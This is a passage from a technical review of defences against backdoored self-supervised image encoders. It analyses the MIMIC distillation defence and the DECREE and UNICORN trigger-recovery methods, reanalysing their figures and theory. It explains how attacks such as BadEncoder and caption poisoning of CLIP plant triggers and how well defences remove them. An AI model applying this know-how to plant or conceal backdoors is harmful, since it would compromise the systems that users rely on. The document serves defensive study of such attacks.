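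The results of Han and colleagues give indirect, mixed evidence about how much the student learns from the teacher and how much from the clean images. With the fine-tuned teacher, warm-up training made no difference to average accuracy, which suggests that a good teacher supplies at least as much as the student could learn from the clean set alone. With the MOTH teacher, on GTSRB under BadEncoder, accuracy was 19.5% for a random student, 55.6% for a warm-up student and 53.0% for the teacher, so the warm-up student seems to have got much of its ability from the 2,500 clean images. On SVHN, random students taught by the fine-tuned encoder were more accurate than the undefended encoders, at 70.9% against 69.3% for BadEncoder and 71.7% against 66.5% for SSL-Backdoor. An encoder trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles may be of little use for recognizing house numbers, and for a task like that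 a defender might lose nothing by training a new encoder from scratch.

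## Can a student copy only the benign part of its teacher?

The distillation methods described so far copy whatever the teacher does on clean images and rely on the backdoor being inactive there. MIMIC, by Han and colleagues, uses the suspect encoder as the teacher without repairing it first. It estimates which of the teacher's layers hold useful, harmless knowledge and copies more from those layers. The student has the same architecture but starts from random weights.

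### From mutual information to layer weights

MIMIC assesses each layer by its mutual information with the final embedding. Mutual information measures how much one random quantity reveals about another:

$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X|Z)$$

Here $H(X)$ is the entropy of $X$, a measure of how uncertain its value is, and $H(X|Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains after learning $Z$. If $X$ is a fair coin toss, its entropy is 1 bit. If $Z$ accurately records the toss, no uncertainty remains, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If $Z$ is the toss of a different coin, the mutual information is 0.

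In MIMIC, $X$ is a layer's output and $Z$ is the embedding. Both consist of many numbers, so calculating the entropies directly is impractical. MIMIC instead uses MINE, which trains a small neural network $T$ to score pairs, each made of one layer output and one embedding. In some pairs both come from the same image, and in others they come from different images. Training raises the quantity

$$\mathrm{avg}_{\text{same}}\,T - \log\left(\mathrm{avg}_{\text{different}}\,e^{T}\right)$$

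which, given enough data, cannot exceed the true mutual information. It is high when $T$ can easily tell matching pairs from mismatched ones.

The defender trains a new scoring network for each layer, using only the clean set. This gives an estimate $m_l$ for each layer $l$, which MIMIC converts into a weight:

$$\beta_l = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1\,\frac{m_l - \bar m}{\sigma(m)}$$

Here $\bar m$ is the mean of the estimates and $\sigma(m)$ is their standard deviation. The constant $\alpha_0$ sets the average weight, and $\alpha_1$ sets how much the weights differ.

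Suppose four layers have estimates of 0.1, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.5. The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the fractions are −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. With $\alpha_0 = 1$ and $\alpha_1 = 0.5$, the weights are 0.3, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.7, so the last layer counts almost six times as much as the first.

With $\alpha_0 = 0.5$, the first weight would be −0.2, and training would reward the student for differing from the teacher in that layer. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the differences between layers, so estimates of 0.801, 0.807, 0.809 and 0.815 would give the same weights as those in the example, even though differences that small could easily be noise.

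### Training the student

Write $f'$ for the suspect encoder and $h$ for the student. MIMIC trains the student on the clean set to minimise

$$L = L_{\cos} + \lambda_1 L_{\mathrm{con}} + \lambda_2 L_{\mathrm{att}}$$

The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance the three terms:

- $L_{\cos}$ is the cosine distance between $f'(x)$ and $h(x)$. It is 0 when the teacher's and student's embeddings point the same way.
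- $L_{\mathrm{con}}$ is the ordinary contrastive loss, applied to the student alone.
- $L_{\mathrm{att}}$ is $\sum_l \beta_l d_l$, where $d_l$ is the distance that NAD measures between the two networks' attention maps at layer $l$.

Han and colleagues call the first two terms together the "clone loss", but only the cosine term copies from the teacher. The contrastive term trains the student directly on the clean images, much as warm-up training did in the earlier study. The layer weights affect only the attention term.

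### Results with 2,000 clean images

Han and colleagues tested MIMIC on 18-layer ResNet encoders trained on CIFAR-10 or STL-10. Both attacks, BadEncoder and SSL-Backdoor, used a white 10-by-10-pixel square as the trigger. The researchers strengthened SSL-Backdoor by poisoning more than half of the target class. Every defence had the same 2,000 clean images, equal to 4% of CIFAR-10. The table gives averages over the two training sets and three downstream tasks for each.

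| Defence | BadEncoder: attack success | BadEncoder: clean accuracy | SSL-Backdoor: attack success | SSL-Backdoor: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.67% | 76.30% | 50.68% | 72.92% |
| Fine-tuning | 17.54% | 68.17% | 16.94% | 70.37% |
| Fine-pruning | 20.99% | 69.64% | 20.48% | 70.44% |
| NAD | 18.69% | 71.48% | 17.31% | 70.78% |
| ANP | 32.49% | 69.29% | 13.74% | 70.70% |
| MOTH | 24.59% | 59.21% | 19.28% | 63.23% |
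| MEDIC | 13.95% | 65.79% | 10.57% | 66.28% |
| MIMIC | 8.14% | 76.77% | 9.84% | 74.46% |

MIMIC had the lowest average attack success rate and the highest average accuracy against both attacks. It also did better than a seventh method, which used triggers recovered by DECREE. All the competing repair methods had to be adapted to encoders, so better adaptations might reduce MIMIC's lead.

MEDIC is the most informative comparison because it also distils into a student with random weights. Against SSL-Backdoor, MEDIC had an attack success rate less than one point higher than MIMIC's, but its accuracy was eight points lower. Against BadEncoder, its attack success rate was about six points higher and its accuracy about eleven points lower. So MIMIC's main advantage over MEDIC is that it keeps more of the encoder's ability.

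The table does not include the best combination from the earlier study, a fine-tuned teacher with a warm-up student. That study used only CIFAR-10 encoders, but it can be roughly compared with MIMIC by averaging MIMIC's results over the same attacks and tasks. Without a defense, both studies average about 80% attack success and 74% to 75% accuracy. The earlier combination reached 12.1% attack success with 69.5% accuracy, and MIMIC reached 8.0% with 75.1%, using 500 fewer clean images. If the set-ups are as similar as the undefended averages suggest, MIMIC improved on both measures.

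Very little of the BadEncoder backdoor seems to have remained after MIMIC. For the CIFAR-10 encoder, the attack success rate afterwards was 8.86% on STL-10, 1.36% on GTSRB and 12.31% on SVHN. The first two are slightly below the rates Jia and colleagues measured without a backdoor, and the SVHN rate is about 25 points below. The large difference on SVHN may be due to a more accurate classifier, which would mistake fewer other digits for the attacker's digit.

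MIMIC also made attacks that used squares of 3 and 5 pixels less successful. Han and colleagues then tried it on ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers backdoored with BadNets, a standard supervised attack, using three triggers. Attack success fell from 100% to between 0.01% and 5.77%, but accuracy also fell, from roughly 84% to 78%. They attribute this loss to the random starting weights. They report that the defender had 0.05% of the data in this test, but that would be only 25 images, so they probably meant 5%.

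### Which part removes the backdoor?

The ablation, which removes parts of the method in turn, used a CIFAR-10 encoder and the GTSRB task. With only the cosine and contrastive terms, the student had an attack success rate of 69.04%, compared with about 3% for a clean encoder. This difference suggests that a randomly initialized student can learn a backdoor from a teacher's embeddings of clean images.

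This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a backdoor stays dormant on clean images. In Saha and colleagues' tests, students distilled with CompRess kept almost none of the backdoor. According to *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, clean-data distillation inevitably erases artificial triggers. But *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) reports weak results for encoder distillation on SVHN and argues that copying embeddings indiscriminately can transfer a backdoor to the student, especially when the distillation images are noisy.

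*BeDKD* (2025) describes a similar risk in text classifiers, where ordinary distillation can pass on both the normal behaviour and the backdoor.

The difference in triggers may explain part of the disagreement. Saha and colleagues used small coloured patches, which rarely occur in photographs. A white square in a corner looks more like the pale background of many photographs, so the backdoor might respond slightly to some clean images and leave traces in their embeddings. Repeating the ablation with a coloured patch would test this.

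It is also unclear why adding attention maps helps, since they come from the same backdoored teacher and the same images and so give the student more information about the teacher. Han and colleagues argue that matching the maps aligns the student's neurons with benign features. Another possibility is that the maps reduce the influence of the cosine term. An attention map records where a layer responds but not which features it responds to, and giving the maps more weight makes exact copying of the embeddings less important. Consistent with this, attack success fell as $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ increased, and the $\lambda_1$ term does not involve the teacher.

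Han and colleagues also report that attack success rose when they removed the mutual-information weighting. This supports using unequal weights, but it does not show that the defender needs to estimate mutual information to choose them. Fixed weights that increase with depth might work equally well, but the ablation did not include them.

In tests that used 1% to 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data as the clean set and STL-10 as the task, more data gave higher accuracy and lower attack success. If the backdoor were completely dormant, the amount of clean data should have had little effect on attack success, as in the earlier study. The trend fits better with a backdoor that leaks slightly, and a student that learns less of it when the images are more varied.

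In another test, up to 25% of the images in the supposedly clean set were poisoned, which would be 500 in a set of 2,000, and MIMIC still reduced attack success. If those images activate the backdoor, the teacher gives them embeddings close to the attack target and the cosine term trains the student to do the same, so the student should learn the backdoor directly. Attack success may have fallen because the student learns mostly from the contrastive term, but its accuracy was close to the teacher's on most tasks, which would be surprising for a network trained on so few images with little help from the teacher. A reduction is also a weaker result than a return to a clean encoder's rate. The test is encouraging, but it doesn't show that untrusted images are safe to use.

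### What the theorem proves

Han and colleagues support the layer weights with a theorem. For an encoder with $n$ layers and final embedding $z$, it states that

$$I(F^0;z) \leq I(F^1;z) \leq \cdots \leq I(F^{n-1};z)$$

where $F^l$ is the whole output of layer $l$. The proof uses the data processing inequality, which states that processing data cannot add information about its source. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output, and the embedding comes last. A layer closer to the embedding therefore shares at least as much information with it as an earlier layer does. In a ResNet this applies to complete blocks, because shortcuts carry information around the individual layers inside them.

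The proof does not require the images to be clean. The same inequalities hold for triggered images, for which $z$ is the embedding the attacker wanted, so the theorem cannot be used to separate benign knowledge from malicious knowledge. BadEncoder works by changing the final embedding, so its effect must be present in the last layers too.

The inequalities also turn out to be equalities in an ordinary encoder, which always gives the same output for the same input. Once a block's output is fixed, so is the embedding, and no uncertainty about it remains:

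$$I(F^l;z) = H(z) - H(z|F^l) = H(z)$$

In theory, the mutual information is the same at every depth, so there is no rising curve for the weights to match. For 2,000 equally likely images with different embeddings, it is $\log_2 2000$, or about 11 bits. Triggered images would also give 11 bits, as long as their embeddings were not exactly identical. For a continuous range of images, the mutual information is generally infinite.

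Researchers ran into a closely related problem when they tried to use mutual information to explain how neural networks learn. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) shows that, for several common types of network, the mutual information between the input and a layer is either infinite or a constant that does not depend on the network's weights. The review *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) calls estimating this quantity in a deterministic network "problematic, if not futile".

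Estimates of mutual information can still measure something useful. Some earlier studies rounded each layer's outputs into bins before calculating mutual information, and found that it fell during training. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) showed that these estimates actually measured clustering. As a network learns to place images of one class close together, more of their outputs share a bin, so the estimate falls even though the exact outputs remain distinct.

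MINE does not use bins, but its estimates probably also depend on how easily a small network can match a layer's output to the right embedding. Matching is harder for an early layer, which outputs many simple local features, than for the last layer, whose output is almost the embedding itself. The estimates should therefore rise with depth in most encoders, with or without a backdoor.

### The gap between clean and triggered images

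The argument for MIMIC rests more on a measurement than on the theorem. In a backdoored encoder, Han and colleagues found that the estimates for clean images rose with depth, while those for triggered images stayed close to zero in every layer. The gap was largest in the last layer. They conclude that this layer holds most of the benign knowledge and is the best one to copy.

A simple explanation for the gap is that BadEncoder makes the embeddings of triggered images almost identical. The scoring network then cannot match each embedding to its image, so its estimate is close to zero at every depth. The gap does indicate a backdoor, but it reflects this clustering and doesn't show that the backdoor is absent from the last layer.

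A defender cannot measure this gap without the trigger. MIMIC calculates its weights from the clean curve alone, which would probably rise in a clean encoder too. The weights therefore make the student copy the later layers more closely, whatever the attacker did. This may help, since later layers have more influence on the embedding, but it does not identify the benign part of this teacher.

### Do the accuracy figures hold up?

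A defender who does not know whether an encoder has a backdoor will sometimes run MIMIC on a clean one, so its effect on clean encoders matters. Han and colleagues report the following accuracies for a clean CIFAR-10 encoder, shown here beside their results for the encoder attacked with BadEncoder:

| Downstream task | Clean encoder, before and after MIMIC | Backdoored encoder, before and after MIMIC |
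|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 75.31% → 72.22% | 75.98% → 72.22% |
| GTSRB | 82.42% → 81.33% | 83.37% → 81.33% |
| SVHN | 57.01% → 75.32% | 68.71% → 75.32% |

After MIMIC, the two students' results match to two decimal places on all three tasks. Students with different teachers would be very unlikely to match this closely by chance. One set of figures may have been copied from the other, so the test is not clear independent evidence that MIMIC is safe to use on a clean encoder.

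SVHN also affects the main averages, because accuracy on it rose after MIMIC in all four tests, by six points on average. Under BadEncoder, average accuracy rose slightly after MIMIC, but without SVHN it fell from 81.45% to 78.64%. Under SSL-Backdoor, the average without SVHN barely changed, from 78.18% to 78.00%. MIMIC still kept more accuracy than most competing methods, but the claim that it doesn't reduce accuracy against BadEncoder depends on including SVHN.

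Removing a backdoor should not by itself make an encoder better at recognizing digits. The original encoders, trained on images of animals and vehicles, may have discarded details that distinguish one digit from another. A student trained for less time on fewer images might keep more of those details, and the downstream classifier could learn to use them from SVHN's more than 70,000 labelled training images. The clean encoder's low score of 57.01% fits this explanation. However, MEDIC also starts from random weights, and its SVHN accuracy under BadEncoder was only 57.05% with the CIFAR-10 encoder, so random initialization alone is not enough to raise accuracy.

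Repairing an encoder does not always raise its SVHN accuracy. In *SSLDefender*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues repaired a CIFAR-10 encoder attacked with BadEncoder, and its SVHN accuracy fell from 71.22% to 64.96%. Their method starts from the suspect encoder's weights. Training a student on the same 2,000 images with the contrastive term alone would show how much of MIMIC's gain on SVHN comes from the teacher.

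### Later tests and related methods

In November 2026, Jin and colleagues tested a version of MIMIC against their own attack, which hides a backdoor in an encoder so that ordinary fine-tuning reactivates it. They used a 50-layer ResNet and a set of aerial photographs in 45 classes. Unlike in the original MIMIC, the teacher was either a clean encoder or a pruned one, and the suspect encoder appears to have been the student, since it would otherwise play no part when the teacher was clean. They repaired the encoder before and after a victim had fine-tuned it, then fine-tuned it again on clean data.

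| Encoder before repair | Teacher | Attack success after MIMIC | After further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor still hidden | Clean | 0.33% | 19.93% |
| Backdoor still hidden | Pruned | 3.80% | 47.49% |
| Already fine-tuned | Clean | 0.33% | 6.70% |
| Already fine-tuned | Pruned | 2.89% | 25.06% |

The low rates for the hidden backdoor are little evidence that the repair worked, because its attack success rate was only 0.01% beforehand. The rates after further fine-tuning are more informative. Fine-tuning the hidden encoder gave a rate of 87.05% without MIMIC and 47.49% with it, so the repair weakened the backdoor considerably but did not reliably remove it. The results also varied widely between runs, with a margin of about 25 points on the rate with MIMIC.

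With a clean teacher, any remaining backdoor must come from the student's starting weights. But some of the 19.93% may not come from a backdoor, since the attackers had optimised the trigger to fool fine-tuned models and it might partly fool a clean one. Either way, the test is weak evidence about MIMIC as Han and colleagues designed it, with a randomly initialised student and the suspect encoder as teacher, but it is another reason not to start the student from the suspect encoder's weights.

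*DEFUSE* compares its defence with four others but not with MIMIC, and Zhang and colleagues also leave MIMIC out of their comparisons. The evidence for MIMIC therefore still comes mainly from the paper that introduced it. Zhang and colleagues use mutual information to help recover a trigger, not to weight layers as MIMIC does. When they trained the suspect encoder only to match a fine-tuned teacher on clean images, BadEncoder's success rate fell from 98.92% to 65.27%. Adding a term that made the encoder treat images with and without the recovered trigger alike reduced it to 0.58%.

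*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to text. The teacher is a frozen copy of the poisoned model and receives only prompts without the trigger. The student starts as another copy and learns to give the teacher's normal response to each prompt, both with and without the trigger. Controlling the teacher's input separates benign from malicious behaviour, so the defender doesn't need to decide which layers are benign. However, the defender must first find the trigger.

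## How can a trigger be recovered without labels?

Neural Cleanse finds a backdoor in a classifier by comparing the sizes of the patterns it recovers for each class. The comparison uses the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the sizes typically vary (*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, 2022).

DECREE, which Feng and colleagues designed for encoders, looks for a single pattern that makes embeddings similar to one another, wherever in the embedding space they end up. It has no classes to try in turn, so there are no other patterns to compare this one with, and it judges the pattern's size against a fixed threshold instead.

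### What triggered images have in common

The method is based on a measurement by Feng and colleagues, who embedded 1,024 random CIFAR-10 images with a clean encoder and a backdoored one, both trained on CIFAR-10. They then averaged the cosine similarity between the embeddings, first without the trigger and then with it.

| Encoder | Similarity without the trigger | Similarity with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
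| Clean | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Backdoored | 0.24 | 0.99 |

Without the trigger, the two encoders are hard to tell apart. The average similarity between the embeddings of two random images is 0.24 for the backdoored encoder and 0.22 for the clean one. A similarity of 0.24 corresponds to an angle of about 76 degrees, so the embeddings usually point in quite different directions. With the trigger, the backdoored encoder's average rises to 0.99, or about 8 degrees, so a frog and a truck get almost the same embedding. The clean encoder's average rises only to 0.29, probably because the images now share one visible feature.

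The high similarity follows from the way BadEncoder works. Its first loss term pulls every triggered image towards the attack target, and embeddings that are all close to one point must also be close to each other. To see how close, scale the embeddings of $N$ triggered images to length 1 and call them $u_1, \dots, u_N$. Let $\bar u$ be their average, and let $r$ be the embedding of the attack target, also scaled to length 1. Then

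$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N} u_p^{\top}u_q = \|\bar u\|^2 \geq (\bar u^{\top} r)^2 = c^2$$

where $c$ is the triggered images' average similarity to the target. The inequality holds because the part of a vector that lies along one direction cannot be longer than the vector itself. An attack that reaches $c = 0.995$ therefore guarantees an average similarity of at least 0.99 among the triggered images.

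The left-hand side doesn't contain $r$, so the defender can look for the backdoor without knowing the attack target. The inequality also suggests that weaker attacks will be harder to find. If triggered images reach a similarity of only 0.8 to the target, the guarantee falls to 0.64, and the search may have much less to detect.

Feng and colleagues report that triggered images gather in a dense area of the embedding space. In their plots, this area is close to the clusters of clean images, so they reason that a small change should be enough to move an image there. A clean encoder has no such area, so giving all images similar embeddings should take a larger change. Such plots reduce hundreds of dimensions to two, which can distort distances, so the sizes of the recovered patterns are better evidence for this idea than the plots.

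### Searching for the smallest pattern

DECREE describes a possible trigger with a pattern $t$, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask $m$, which gives the share of each pixel that the pattern replaces. Stamping them on an image $x$ gives a new image $x'$. For the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, and for colour channel $c$, the new value is

$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,t_{i,j,c}$$

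A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel unchanged, 1 replaces it with the pattern, and 0.3 mixes 30% of the pattern with 70% of the image. The same mask value applies to red, green and blue. For BadEncoder's white square, the mask is 1 on a block of 10 by 10 pixels and 0 everywhere else.

The formula in Feng and colleagues' paper defines the mask the other way round, as the share of each pixel that is kept. But their method makes the mask as small as possible, which, taken literally, would give a mask of 0 everywhere and replace every image completely. The mask sizes they report make sense only if the mask is the share replaced.

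The search starts from a random mask and pattern. It stamps them on a batch of 128 clean images, embeds the results with the suspect encoder $f'$, and averages the cosine similarity over all pairs in the batch. It then adjusts the mask and pattern to solve

$$\min_{m,\,t}\ \|m\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\cos\left(f'(x'_p),\,f'(x'_q)\right) > 0.99$$

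Here $N$ is the batch size and $\|m\|_1$ is the sum of the mask's values. The encoder's weights stay fixed. The average includes each image paired with itself, which always gives 1, but in a batch of 128 this makes almost no difference.

The search has to require similarity between stamped images, or the mask would shrink to nothing. It also has to minimize the pattern's size, because otherwise it could cover every image completely with the same pattern, making the stamped images identical, with a similarity of 1 in any encoder. Since covering the whole image always satisfies the similarity constraint, even a clean encoder has a smallest pattern that satisfies it, and the test depends on how large that pattern is.

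This optimisation may stop before it reaches the smallest pattern, so the size it finds is an upper limit on the true minimum. A small result shows that a small pattern with this effect exists, but such a pattern may also exist when the result is large. An imperfect search will therefore tend to miss backdoors and should not itself cause false alarms. False alarms are still possible because a clean encoder may have a small pattern of its own.

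### Scoring the pattern

The raw size depends on the size of the images, so DECREE divides it by the largest value it could have:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\|m\|_1}{\|\hat x\|_1}$$

where $\hat x$ is the input with the largest possible sum. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ values, each at most 1, so the denominator is 3,072. To match this, the numerator counts the mask once for each colour channel. DECREE flags the encoder as backdoored if the score is below 0.1.

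For encoders with the standard white square as the trigger, the recovered pattern had an average norm of 114. DECREE flags these encoders because their score, $114/3{,}072 = 0.037$, is well below the threshold. The true trigger covers 100 pixels in three channels, or 300 values (9.8% of the image), so the recovered pattern is little more than a third of its size.

Feng and colleagues attribute this to the encoder learning only part of the trigger. The encoder always received the complete square during the attack, but it may respond only to an edge or a corner, and the search removes the parts that don't affect its response. The mask can also have a smaller norm because it replaces pixels only partly. A full-sized square at 38% strength would have the same norm of 114.

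The same thing happened with other sizes of square:

| True trigger | Share of the image | Score of the recovered pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 2.4% | 0.012 |
| 7 × 7 | 4.8% | 0.014 |
| 10 × 10 | 9.8% | 0.037 |
| 12 × 12 | 14.0% | 0.044 |
| 14 × 14 | 19.1% | 0.049 |

Feng and colleagues use these results to justify the threshold. They argue that a trigger covering more than a fifth of the image would be too conspicuous for an attacker to use. All the smaller triggers scored well below 0.1.

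The colour of the trigger made more difference than its size. Green and purple squares of the standard size had average scores of 0.082 and 0.081, more than twice the score for white. Each average covers five encoders, so one or two of the five could have scored above 0.1. It is unclear why colour matters this much. Moving the white square gave scores of 0.044 at the centre and 0.040 at the upper left. Patches with a random texture scored 0.016, and those with a more elaborate texture scored 0.019.

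On larger images, the recovered pattern can be bigger than the trigger. The ImageNet and CLIP encoders take images of 224 by 224 pixels, with 150,528 values, and the trigger was a square of 24 by 24 pixels, or 1.1% of the image. In the examples that Feng and colleagues show, the recovered patterns had norms of about 8,000, more than four times the size of the real trigger, and scores of 0.053 to 0.054. If the real trigger also satisfies the similarity constraint, which seems likely after a successful attack, the search stopped far from the smallest pattern. The method still gave the right answer because the clean encoders shown for comparison scored 0.111 and 0.167, although 0.111 is not far above the threshold. Detection requires a gap between the scores of clean and backdoored encoders, so the recovered pattern does not have to match the trigger closely.

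### Results on 444 encoders

The main test covered 111 clean encoders and 333 backdoored ones. Most of the backdoored encoders came from BadEncoder, which Feng and colleagues applied to ordinary image encoders and to CLIP's image encoder, with an image as the attack target. The rest came from Carlini and Terzis's attack on CLIP, which targets a caption. It fine-tunes the encoder on triggered images paired with captions such as "a photo of a truck", so that any triggered image embeds close to those words.

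The three attack targets for each type of encoder were a priority-road sign from GTSRB, a "one" from SVHN and a truck from STL-10. The caption attack used the corresponding words instead. The accuracy figures below compare the clean encoders with an equal number of backdoored ones for each target.

| Attack target | Encoder | Clean encoders flagged | Backdoored encoders missed | Accuracy (sign / "one" / truck) |
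|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 90 | 96.7% / 96.7% / 96.7% |
| Image | ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 90 | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Image | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 45 | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Image | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0 of 12 | 0 of 36 | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Image | ResNet-50, CLIP | 0 of 12 | 0 of 36 | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Caption | ResNet-50, CLIP | 0 of 12 | 3 of 36 | 100% / 87.5% / 100% |

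DECREE misclassified five encoders in all, for an accuracy of 98.9%. The two false alarms lower the accuracy for all three targets in the first row, because each comparison uses the same clean encoders.

DECREE did worst on attacks that targeted captions containing the word "one". It classified all twelve clean encoders correctly but missed three of the twelve backdoored ones, for an accuracy of 87.5%. Feng and colleagues explain that a caption attack has many targets, since the same word appears in captions such as "a blurry photo of a truck" and "a good photo of a truck", so the triggered images are less tightly grouped than when they all move towards one image. This is plausible, but DECREE missed none of the attacks with "truck" and "priority", which used the same list of 18 caption templates. Something about the word "one" may matter too, or the difference may be chance, with only twelve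 backdoored encoders per target. A slightly higher threshold would have caught all three missed encoders, but a defender would have to know which kind of attack to expect.

The area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on the choice of threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored encoder scores lower than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give 0.5, and DECREE reached 0.998 over all 444 encoders. It put fewer than a hundred of the nearly 37,000 pairs of one clean and one backdoored encoder in the wrong order. Within the ImageNet and CLIP groups the value was 1.000, so in each group some threshold would have separated clean from backdoored encoders almost perfectly.

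These figures describe strong attacks. Feng and colleagues included an encoder backdoored with BadEncoder only if the attack succeeded on at least 99% of triggered images, and they also set a minimum strength for the caption attack. By the inequality above, such encoders should be the easiest to detect. In smaller tests, DECREE missed SSL-Backdoor and CTRL.

The false-alarm rate for CLIP is also based on few independent cases, despite the number of encoders. All the CLIP encoders started from one network released by OpenAI, which Feng and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet, so the clean ones are probably very similar. The clean example has exactly the same norm for both CLIP attacks, which suggests that the two clean groups may be the same twelve encoders.

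*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) later gave some independent support. It ran DECREE on two CLIP vision transformers, ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-L/14. The backdoored versions were trained on 500,000 image-caption pairs, of which 1,500 had a trigger and a caption containing the word "banana".

| Trigger | Score, ViT-B/32 | Score, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean encoder) | 0.147 | 0.301 |
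| Patch of random noise | 0.021 | 0.019 |
| Noise blended into the whole image | 0.044 | 0.036 |
| Slight warping of the whole image | 0.092 | 0.044 |

The fixed threshold of 0.1 would have classified all eight encoders correctly, although only narrowly for warping in the smaller network. The clean scores differ by a factor of two, so a single threshold for every architecture seems somewhat arbitrary. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* instead compares each suspect with a clean encoder of the same architecture. This is a better test when such an encoder is available, but a defender who trusts the clean encoder might use it instead of the suspect.

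The results for the two whole-image triggers are surprising because DECREE looks for small patterns. The blended trigger mixes 20% noise with 80% of the image. In DECREE's terms, its mask is 0.2 everywhere, so the true trigger would score 0.2 and count as clean. The search instead found a pattern with a similar effect and less than a quarter of the size. Warping moves pixels, so no fixed mask and pattern can reproduce it, but the search found a small substitute for it too. DECREE can therefore detect some triggers it cannot represent, as long as the backdoor also responds to a small pattern.

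### Time and data

Each DECREE search took about 16 seconds for a ResNet-18 and 20 seconds for a ResNet-34. On the same encoders, ABS took 2.8 and 5.5 minutes and Neural Cleanse took 4.8 and 9.7 minutes, not counting training a downstream classifier for them to scan. DECREE is faster mainly because it runs one search per encoder, while the other two check every class. The timings are for images of 32 by 32 pixels, and larger encoders and images would presumably take longer.

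Feng and colleagues normally gave DECREE 1,000 unlabelled images, 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The score for backdoored encoders was 0.037 with 1,000 images, 0.035 with 100 and 0.034 with 50. A defender can therefore recover a small pattern from a backdoored encoder with as few as 50 images.

It is less certain that 50 images are enough to recognize a clean encoder as clean. A pattern that works on 50 images is easier to find than one that works on 1,000, which may be why the scores fell slightly. Scores for clean encoders could fall too, and some clean encoders were already close to the threshold. The test with fewer images gives scores only for backdoored encoders, so it doesn't measure false alarms. A defender with very few clean images would want to run the search on a known clean encoder too, using the same images.

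The images do not have to come from the encoder's training data. Feng and colleagues used STL-10 images to test encoders trained on CIFAR-10, and the scores of clean and backdoored encoders remained clearly separate. They argue that the choice of images should not matter much, because the attacker has tied the trigger to the target for all kinds of images. The test was fairly mild, though, since the two datasets share nine of their ten classes. Results might differ with X-rays or satellite photographs, especially for clean encoders, which could give similar embeddings to all images of an unfamiliar kind even without an added pattern.

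The CLIP encoders also count as a test without the original training data, since OpenAI has not released CLIP's training set. But Feng and colleagues had fine-tuned those encoders on ImageNet, so if they also used ImageNet images for the search, the data was not really new to the encoders.

### Is the recovered pattern the real trigger?

Any neural network, even a clean one, can be misled by adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input optimised to alter the output. *DISTIL*, which proposes another way to invert triggers, argues that current methods do not ensure that the pattern they find is a real trigger rather than such a perturbation. The objection applies to DECREE, since its constraint requires only that the stamped images have similar embeddings.

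Some evidence suggests that DECREE finds the attacker's trigger in simple cases. The true trigger in the main experiments was a white square in the lower right corner. The patterns recovered from backdoored encoders were concentrated towards that corner, while those from clean encoders were spread over the whole image. An arbitrary perturbation would not be expected to concentrate towards the corner the attacker had chosen.

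*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* describes a case where the recovered pattern was misleading. The trigger was a faint set of stripes over the whole image, and the attack target was again "banana". When the researchers stamped the recovered pattern on images, the backdoored CLIP model consistently labelled them "television". A clean CLIP model also labelled every stamped image "television", so the pattern exploited a weakness that existed before the attack.

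The researchers found the real target by comparing the two models' scores for each class on the stamped images. The scores differed most for "banana", so the pattern had affected the backdoor slightly, though not enough to change the label. This comparison requires a clean copy of the model and a list of classes that includes the attacker's target, which a defender examining an unfamiliar encoder may not have.

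The size test may still be valid despite this case. Getting the same label for every image is a weaker condition than giving all the images an average similarity of 0.99, so the clean model might still have needed a much larger pattern to satisfy DECREE's constraint. But the case does show that a recovered pattern doesn't necessarily reveal what the attacker wanted. This matters more for repair than for detection, because training an encoder to ignore the wrong pattern may leave the backdoor in place.

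### Searching towards a reference image

A search with a definite target has a better chance of finding the pattern that the attacker planted. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, tried this on encoders as an extension of a method for classifiers. The defender collects one reference image for each class that might be the attack target, and runs a separate search for each of them. For candidate $k$, with reference image $r_k$, the search maximises

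$$\mathrm{avg}_x\,\cos\left(f'(x'),\,f'(r_k)\right)$$

where $x'$ is again image $x$ with the current pattern on it. DECREE requires the stamped images to be similar to each other, but UNICORN requires them to be similar to the reference image. The reference images thus take the place of the labels that Neural Cleanse would try in turn.

UNICORN's other main difference is that it can search for more than patches. Before stamping, a small network $P$ converts the image into another representation, and afterwards a second network $Q$ converts it back:

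$$x' = Q\left((1-m)\odot P(x) + m\odot t\right)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication value by value. The search trains $P$ and $Q$ together with the mask and pattern. If $P$ and $Q$ leave the image unchanged, the formula is the same as the earlier stamping formula. With other choices of $P$ and $Q$, a small mask can represent a change of colour or a slight warp across the whole image.

This much freedom would let the search produce almost any image, so Wang and colleagues add constraints. Applying $P$ and then $Q$ to an unmarked image must nearly reproduce it, the mask may cover at most 10% of the new representation, and the stamped image must still look like the original. The part of the network's internal activity that responds to the trigger must also determine the output, even when the rest of the activity comes from a different image. During the search, a solution incurs a large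 penalty for each constraint it violates and none for those it satisfies.

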